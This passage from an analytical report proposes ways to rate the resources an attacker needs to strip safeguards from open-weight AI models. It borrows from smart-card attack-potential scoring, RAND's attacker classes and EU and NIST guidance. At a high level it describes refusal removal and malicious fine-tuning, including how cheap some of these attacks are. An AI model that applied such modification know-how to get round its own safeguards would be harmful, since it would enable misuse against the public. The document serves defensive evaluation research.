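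The table compares the three methods on two invented attacks. In both, access is unlimited, an expert takes a month to work out the attack using public information, and a proficient person repeats it in a week. For the security box, the expert needs one working test device and the proficient person needs one device in full operation.

| Method | With specialised equipment | With standard equipment |
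|---|---|---|
| General | 14: resists Enhanced-Basic | 10: resists Basic |
| Smart cards | 21: resists Enhanced-Basic | 17: resists Basic |
| Security boxes | 22: resists Enhanced-Basic | 18: resists Enhanced-Basic |

The bands mostly agree, but the totals differ a lot, so a score of 17 means little unless the evaluator also names the method. A separate table for AI models could make ratings of different models more comparable, but a model's total could no longer be compared directly with a smart card's.

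ENISA also sets rules for details that evaluators might otherwise treat differently. For security boxes, a day counts as 8 hours of work and a month as 180 hours. Evaluators divide the running time of an unattended machine by three, because it can run around the clock. AI evaluators would need a similar rule, since training runs often continue overnight. Under ENISA's rule, a 17-hour run would count as less than 6 hours, which fits within one 8-hour day.

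Another part of the document classifies more than 50 tools. A soldering iron is standard, a digital oscilloscope is specialised and a three-dimensional X-ray scanner is bespoke. Industry experts drew up the list, and ENISA expects to revise it. According to the document, evaluators might have to treat bespoke equipment as specialised if attackers can rent it. This supports rating computing power by how easily attackers can rent it.

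Evaluators of security boxes can also consult a catalogue that describes types of attack and gives hints on how to rate each one. According to the entry on tamper-evident seals, for example, some come off with a hairdryer, while others are very hard to remove without leaving a trace. Bergé and Furgel (2015), in *Addendum to CEM*, proposed a similar catalogue for separation kernels, which are programs that keep other software on the same computer isolated. They included example ratings, so evaluators would have had worked cases to compare with their own.

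ENISA requires evaluators to justify each value, and the developer may challenge it before certification. If the evaluator and developer cannot agree, the certification body decides. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec explain that every laboratory in the EU scheme must be accredited, and that those working at the "high" assurance level must also demonstrate their technical ability to a national authority.

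All this probably makes ratings more consistent, but none of these sources reports by how much. It also works less well outside the products it was designed for. The Polish laboratory, though accredited, found no widely recognised catalogue of attacks for software and had to borrow its points from CSPN, a French certification scheme.

### Why smart card ratings suit software badly

GlobalPlatform, the industry body for secure devices, has been trying to fill this gap. O'Donoghue, who chairs its group of attack experts, explains in slides from May 2026 why the smart card method is poorly suited to connected devices and their software.

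Smart cards often share secret keys, so extracting a key from one card can compromise a whole class of cards. Many connected devices have their own keys, so extracting one compromises only that device unless the attacker finds an easy way to repeat the attack on others. Card evaluators concentrate on physical attacks because a card's software is fairly simple. For example, they score how hard it is to remove a chip's packaging, which is irrelevant to an attack over the internet. Unlike most cards, connected devices also receive regular software updates.

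Physical attacks don't matter for open-weight models, but a released model is still more like a smart card than a phone, because its copies are identical and the developer can't update them. A sector table for connected devices would therefore need further changes before evaluators could use it for models.

O'Donoghue also complains that the smart card method does not really consider attacks with several parts. His example is an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor, which combined four separate flaws. Each flaw scores only 6 to 8 points for identification, since one expert with standard equipment can find it within a month. But most flaws of this kind are useless on their own, and successful remote attacks on such protected areas are rare.

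The total depends on how evaluators rate the combination. Adding the four scores would give between 24 and 32 points for identification alone, but ENISA's security box rules forbid this because it would count the same expert and the same tools four times. Rating the whole path with the smart card points gives a much lower figure. Identification scores about 11 points: 5 for taking more than a month, 5 for needing an expert and 1 for standard equipment. If a proficient person can repeat the attack within an hour using standard equipment, exploitation adds 4. The total of 15 is too low for any rating, although attackers rarely carry out an attack like this.

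Evaluators of AI models will face the same problem when a modifier has to combine several steps, such as removing refusals, restoring missing knowledge and building software that lets the model use tools. A single score for the whole path avoids double counting, but may give too little weight to the difficulty of making the steps work together.

O'Donoghue's group plans to produce an attack catalogue, a rating method for software and guidance on searching for flaws. Each member organisation can send up to two qualified people, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The group's advice does not bind laboratories, which must reach their own conclusions. The group also suggests describing three levels of resistance in words. For example, "low" covers attackers with little knowledge of the target, limited time and public tools, while "advanced" covers those with deep knowledge and plenty of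 time. These descriptions are less precise than points, but they give more information about the attacker than a points total does.

### What AI evaluation has and lacks

AI evaluation has some of the same means of keeping ratings consistent, but not the institutions that make evaluators use them:

| Means | Cards and security boxes | Released AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Points and bands for the sector | Published and revised | None appear to exist |
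| Shared attacks | Catalogues for evaluators | *TamperBench* applies nine types of attack in a consistent way, but gives no effort ratings |
| Expert group | Industry groups advise on attacks and ratings | Researchers test each other's defences, but no group appears to agree levels for the five factors |
| Oversight | Accredited laboratories, with a certification body to settle disputes | Government institutes and outside reviewers test some models, but nobody appears to have the final say on a rating |

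The lack of oversight is already a practical problem. When METR reviewed the gpt-oss study, it could ask OpenAI to disclose its threshold but could not require it to. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer would have had to state the claim, and the certification body could have overruled the developer's view of how hard an attack was.

The best first step is probably a catalogue with example ratings. It would cost much less than a system of licensed laboratories, and evaluators could use it straight away. An entry might give the type of a published attack, list the computing, data and staff time it required, and explain why it needs an expert rather than a proficient person. Evaluators could then rate a new attack by comparing it with similar entries. New points and bands should come later, once enough attacks have been rated to show whether the existing points and bands rank attacks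 sensibly.

Unlike hardware laboratories, AI evaluators can also copy a model exactly and repeat an attack without damaging anything, so measuring how well they agree is fairly easy. To see whether they assign the same levels, five teams could each rate the same ten attacks from complete records. The teams could then attack the same model independently, with equal budgets, to see whether they find equally easy attacks. The second test may well produce more disagreement, given how much the results for TAR depended on who ran the attacks.

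## How developers, evaluators and regulators state attacker resources now

Developers, evaluators and regulators already describe attackers in several ways that don't use the five factors. The factors are worth adopting only if they make readers better able to tell, from the documents for two releases, which one withstands the stronger modifier.

Ash and Birch are two imagined models that, as released, do not give a certain kind of harmful help. Ash has the necessary knowledge but refuses to share it, and a proficient person can remove its refusals in an afternoon with $20 of rented computing. Birch lacks the knowledge. The easiest way to add it takes a machine learning expert and a subject specialist ten weeks, $5,000 of computing, and $150,000 for records that their owner releases to very few people.

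Using the general Common Criteria points, with data scored under equipment, Ash gets 3 and Birch gets 25 (10 for time, 8 for expertise and 7 for equipment). Any good way of describing attackers should at least rank Birch above Ash.

### Scores that people already apply to language models

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply attack potential to AI models. The nearest work applies general scoring systems for software weaknesses to attacks on language models. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review of threats to systems built on these models, rates attacks with both CVSS and the risk rating method of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Only OWASP's method counts the attacker's skill. The review suggests that skill may no longer be much of an obstacle, since attackers can find ready-made exploits and ask a language model to explain them.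 It treats the resources an attack requires as more important.

OWASP's overall score is hard to use for comparing attackers because it also includes harm. Analysts average eight values for likelihood, average another set for impact, and multiply the two averages. One attack in the review gets 5.75 for both, so its overall score is 33.1. Another gets 4.75 for likelihood and 6.75 for impact, and its overall score is 32.1, so a reader who saw only the overall scores would not know that the second attack is less likely but more damaging.

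The skill values may not vary much either. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* includes eight ratings of white-box jailbreaks, which exploit access to a model's internals. The attacker's skill is between 5 and 7 on OWASP's scale in all eight, a narrow range for telling a hobbyist from a specialist.

### What recent releases report

Mistral, a French developer, put its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 online as a preview on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Between the preview and the planned release, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with reduced moderation and expanded hacking abilities. Testing this version is sensible for an open release because it resembles what a modifier would have after removing refusals. Readers would also need to know how long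 the testers worked, what equipment they used and what they achieved before treating the tests as evidence about modifiers.

When it released the weights, Mistral reported that the model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious hacking requests across the relevant parts of three public tests. It measured 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3, 84% for Gemma 4 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures describe how the models behave before anyone modifies them. If a one-command tool can remove the refusals from all five, they all score 0 for refusal removal, and an attacker can eliminate the differences in their refusal rates in an afternoon.

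Mistral also advertises the model's hacking ability, including a 93% success rate on 40 exercises from security competitions. It presents this as an advantage for defenders, who often have to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it. A developer who advertises an ability is not claiming that the model lacks it, so the developer doesn't need to state an attacker budget for that ability. But anyone who relies on the refusal rate as a safeguard does need to state one.

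Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and agent work, on 1 December. Its announcement presents modification as a benefit, since customers can adapt Ergo with their own data. Ergo has its own licence. *Amazon Ergo* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, describes the licence as more generous than its name suggests, though not open source. Because a licence sets out permitted uses, it is not evidence of what people could do with a model.

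In one of Amazon's comparisons of coding ability, Ergo scored 74.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's newer model, scored 77.9. Buyers have no similar shared scale for comparing the two models' resistance to modification.

OpenAI has gone furthest in describing who might modify a released model. Its *gpt-oss model card* warns that "determined attackers" could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals or optimise them directly for harm. "Determined" describes motivation, which Common Criteria leaves out of the score, and a determined attacker may have only a laptop. Wallace and colleagues specified the attacker's resources in their separate study of malicious fine-tuning.

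OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify content against a policy the user supplies. According to *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, they were fine-tuned from gpt-oss without additional biological or cybersecurity data. OpenAI therefore carried over its earlier worst-case estimate instead of repeating the attack. It also tested how the models behave in ordinary chat, a use it doesn't recommend, because anyone with the weights can use the models that way.

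Carrying over the estimate is reasonable as far as the models are concerned, because classification training is unlikely to teach them much about biology. But attackers' tools improve while a model stays the same, so the estimate needs to include the date of the original tests.

| Release | What developers or evaluators report | Modifier described |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 96.6% refusal of malicious hacking requests; tests by vetted partners with reduced moderation | Partners described by type of organisation |
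| Amazon Ergo | Coding and agent scores; customisation as a benefit | Customers with their own data |
| Kimi K3 | Hacking tests by the British and US government institutes | None: the institutes tested it without malicious fine-tuning |
| gpt-oss | Malicious fine-tuning in biology and hacking | Technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of seven figures in dollars |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Worst-case estimate carried over from gpt-oss; safety tests in chat | The same as for gpt-oss |

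Comparing how well models resist modification also requires details of their safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that filtering training data worked well in some studies but seemed ineffective in gpt-oss. They can't compare the cases precisely, partly because model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered out and how much computing the filtering used. Without those details, it would be hard to explain why one filtered model resisted modification and another didn't, even if the modifier's exact budget were known.

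### Novices and experts in safety frameworks

Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that defines dangerous levels of ability and what the company will do when a model reaches them. The definitions often mention the type of person the model could help. In Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns a model that could guide malicious actors without subject expertise in developing and using them. The threshold for hacking concerns help for moderately skilled actors. OpenAI's framework distinguishes between helping a novice create a known biological threat (High) and helping an expert develop a new one (Critical).

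These look like Common Criteria expertise levels, but they describe the person the model helps, who may not be the person who modifies it. Birch's modifiers are two specialists, and the person who benefits from their work could be a novice. If a framework's threshold is "meaningful help to a novice", it defines success, but evaluators still have to specify who is modifying the model.

Some levels don't involve the user's skill. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a closed model that reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access but no human direction, it can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them. A higher level here means that the user contributes less, so it doesn't measure how much work a modifier would need to do.

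The tests used to apply a framework have the same limitation. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) applied Amazon's framework to Nova 2.0 Lite, a closed model, using benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. These tests are reasonable for a model that stays on Amazon's servers. For an open-weight model, evaluators would have to repeat them on versions that a capable team had tried to make dangerous.

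A capability level alone can't distinguish Ash from Birch, because both are below the threshold as released and above it once somebody has made the necessary modifications.

### RAND's classes of attacker

The most specific descriptions of AI attackers come from work on theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, define five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) for attackers who might steal a closed model's weights. Each class has a limit on people, time and money:

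| Class | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person broadly capable in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
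| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The classes also cover what attackers have before they start, such as servers for launching attacks or, for a state, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

Each higher OC class has at least as much of every resource as the class below it. A defence that stops OC3 should therefore also stop OC2, and nobody has to decide how many months are worth one expert. The same property makes dominance, as defined by Breier and Hou, more reliable than a total. Readers can have some confidence in ranking a model that resists OC3 above one that resists OC2.

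The classes would place Ash and Birch correctly. An OC1 attacker has enough time and money to modify Ash. Modifying Birch takes two specialists, ten weeks and $155,000, which is beyond an OC2 attacker's means but well within an OC3 attacker's.

But the steps between levels are very large. If "several" means three, an OC2 attacker has three person-weeks and an OC3 attacker has 30 person-months, about 40 times as much, along with 100 times the money. Most realistic attempts at capability training would fall between the two. A model that an attacker could modify with $15,000 of work and one that would take $900,000 would both be labeled "resists OC2".

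Real teams also don't fit RAND's classes neatly. A computing budget above $1 million, like the one in the gpt-oss study, falls in OC4, but the attacker Wallace and colleagues describe doesn't need OC4's 100 people. RAND also wrote the classes for attackers who steal weights. Someone modifying open weights needs skill in machine learning or virology, which skill in information security can't replace, and has no use for a hidden server network because the weights can be downloaded legally. A version for modifiers would keep the people, time and money but replace most of the other criteria.

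### From effort to expected harm

In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe the developer of an imagined AI assistant. The developer has a red team attack the assistant's safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer then uses an "uplift model" to calculate how far the extra effort would discourage misuse, and builds a safety case on the result.

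A simplified version shows the reasoning:

expected harm per year = *N* × *p*(*E* − *s*) × *H*

Here *N* is the number of people who try, *E* is the effort each is willing to put in, *s* is the effort the safeguards use up, *p* is the chance of success with the remaining effort, and *H* is the harm from one success. If *s* is larger than *E*, people give up and *p* is zero.

Suppose 100 people attempt a harmful project each year, each gives up after 30 days, and every day spent on the project itself adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. Removing Ash's safeguards takes half a day, which leaves 29.5 days and a 2.95% chance each, or about three successes a year. Birch would take a team of two 70 days to modify, so all 100 people give up. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a safeguard that takes half a day to remove makes almost no difference.

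For a hosted assistant, *s* can remain high because each user has to evade the safeguards and the developer can block a method that becomes popular. The procedure also provides a continuous signal of risk during deployment, so the developer can respond quickly to new threats.

Once the weights are public, only one group has to spend the time *s*. If an organisation spends the ten weeks on Birch and publishes the result, *s* falls to zero for everyone else, and the uplift model predicts three successes a year, slightly more than for the original Ash. The developer sees no signal and can't respond. An uplift model for an open release would therefore need another input, the chance that somebody publishes a modified copy within a given time.

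Measured effort is useful for comparing releases. If modifying Ash took half a day and modifying Birch took 20 person-weeks, a reader can rank the two models, provided that the red teams were about equally skilled. The uplift model also includes the number of likely attackers. Attack potential deliberately leaves this number out, but anyone deciding whether to release a model has to estimate it.

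### Limits in dollars or training steps

Many researchers state how much fine-tuning a safeguard withstands. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the number of fine-tuning steps as the usual measure. According to the essay, refusal training fails within a few steps, while TAR resists hundreds.

Training steps are too imprecise a unit to serve as a scale of attacker effort. The UK AI Security Institute has stated that modifiers can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with dozens of examples. That sounds far worse than hundreds of steps, but both descriptions could fit the same attack if it goes through the examples many times.

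Dollars are a better measure because they combine computing, purchased data and wages, and most readers have a feel for them. Another reason, given in the essay, is that AI agents can increasingly do the engineering needed to defeat a safeguard. If agents reduce the need for expertise, tamper resistance largely becomes a matter of making the attack more expensive, and the expertise factor would add little to a dollar figure.

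This isn't right yet, though it may turn out to be. The agents that Lim, Huang and colleagues studied were good at fixing bugs but poor at changing strategy, and a new safeguard is likely to require a change of strategy. Some data also has no market price. An attacker with $10 million may be unable to buy the records that Birch's modifiers needed, because the owner sells only to people it trusts.

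A dollar limit ranks Ash and Birch correctly, at $20 and $155,000 before wages. But it needs a date, since computing gets cheaper. It also needs a description of the attacks the money paid for, since a developer could spend $155,000 on runs with unsuitable data and learn very little.

### What European and US texts ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose such a risk.

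Signatories testing such a model have to match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the scenario they are considering. Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, for example through fine-tuning, better prompts or added tools. The code also calls for safeguards that take account of the release strategy and withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks.

This is the right principle for an inability claim, because it ties the strength of the test to the strength of the attacker. But each company decides which misuse actors are relevant and what they can do. One developer could test against a lone graduate and another against a well-funded laboratory, and both could reasonably claim to have followed the code. Much of the detail goes to the European Commission's AI Office in a report on the model. Companies need to publish only a summary, and only where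 this helps to assess or reduce the risks. The regulator may therefore be able to compare Ash with Birch even if a hospital cannot.

The code is more specific about theft. Signatories must set a security goal that identifies the threat actors their protections should stop. This duty ends when the developer publishes or deletes the weights, so it no longer applies once an open release lets anyone modify the model.

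Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The company then has its own legal duties, such as documentation, but only for the changes it made. The threshold determines when these duties apply and is not an attacker budget, although a reader could easily mistake it for one.

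For gpt-oss, a third of the original training compute is 700,000 GPU-hours, which costs $1.4 million at $2 an hour. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. At the speed that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues measured on H100 chips, running that many operations would cost about $3.3 million and $33,000 respectively.

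The threshold spares the many small businesses that adapt models from being treated as providers, and it does that well. It does not measure how much effort it takes to make a model dangerous. The longest fine-tuning attacks by O'Brien and colleagues used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, a share roughly 600 times smaller than the threshold's one third. Removing a model's refusals in an afternoon falls even further below it. A developer who tested only modifications large enough to create a new provider would miss the attacks that need little compute, and one who tested nothing above the threshold would miss those that need the most.

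In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second public draft, from January 2025, advises developers to profile the people who might misuse a model and to consider their capabilities when measuring the risk. As with the European code, developers write their own profiles, so two companies may not use the same scale.

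The UK AI Security Institute recommends worst-case testing of open-weight models with adversarial fine-tuning before release, and giving auditors full access so that they can modify the model themselves. It has also written an example checklist of questions for summarising how a developer managed the risks of an open release. An attacker budget would fit naturally in such a checklist, because developers could fill in the same entries for each model.

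### Ash and Birch on each scale

The table uses invented refusal rates, chosen to show that a model can refuse more often and still be easier to modify.

| Form | Ash | Birch | Does it rank Birch higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate as released | 97% | 90% | No, it ranks Ash higher |
| Capability level as released | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | No |
| EU code or NIST profile | Tested against relevant misuse actors | Tested against relevant misuse actors | Only if the developers disclose comparable profiles |
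| RAND class | Falls to OC1 | Resists OC2, falls to OC3 | Yes |
| Measured effort | Half a person-day | 20 person-weeks | Yes, if the red teams had similar skills |
| Dollars, without wages | $20 | $155,000 | Yes |
| Common Criteria points | 3 | 25 | Yes |

For two models this far apart, a dollar figure works as well as five factors and is much easier to produce. It works less well when the models are closer. Suppose Ash's developer adds a safeguard that raises the cost of removing refusals to $155,000, but a proficient person can still do it within a week using public data and a rented cluster. The two models would then cost the same to modify and, judged by money, fall in the same RAND class.

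Ash scores 8 on the factors (1 for time, 3 for proficiency and 4 for a specialised cluster), and Birch still scores 25. The difference is real, because anyone with the money could modify Ash next week, while modifying Birch also requires two kinds of specialist and the cooperation of whoever holds the records.

The Common Criteria factors work less well when attacks differ mainly in scale, because their points stop rising at the top levels. A dollar figure or RAND's classes would distinguish a $5 million attack from a $500 million one, and RAND's classes also account for team size.

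The draft declaration in the worked rating avoids some of this by listing computing costs and staff next to the points. One more line giving the number of people and the total spending, including wages, would also let a reader place the modifier in a RAND-style class. Persuading developers to fill in such a declaration is harder. Among these releases, OpenAI's account of gpt-oss comes closest to providing this information, though it gives neither the staff time nor an exact computing cost.
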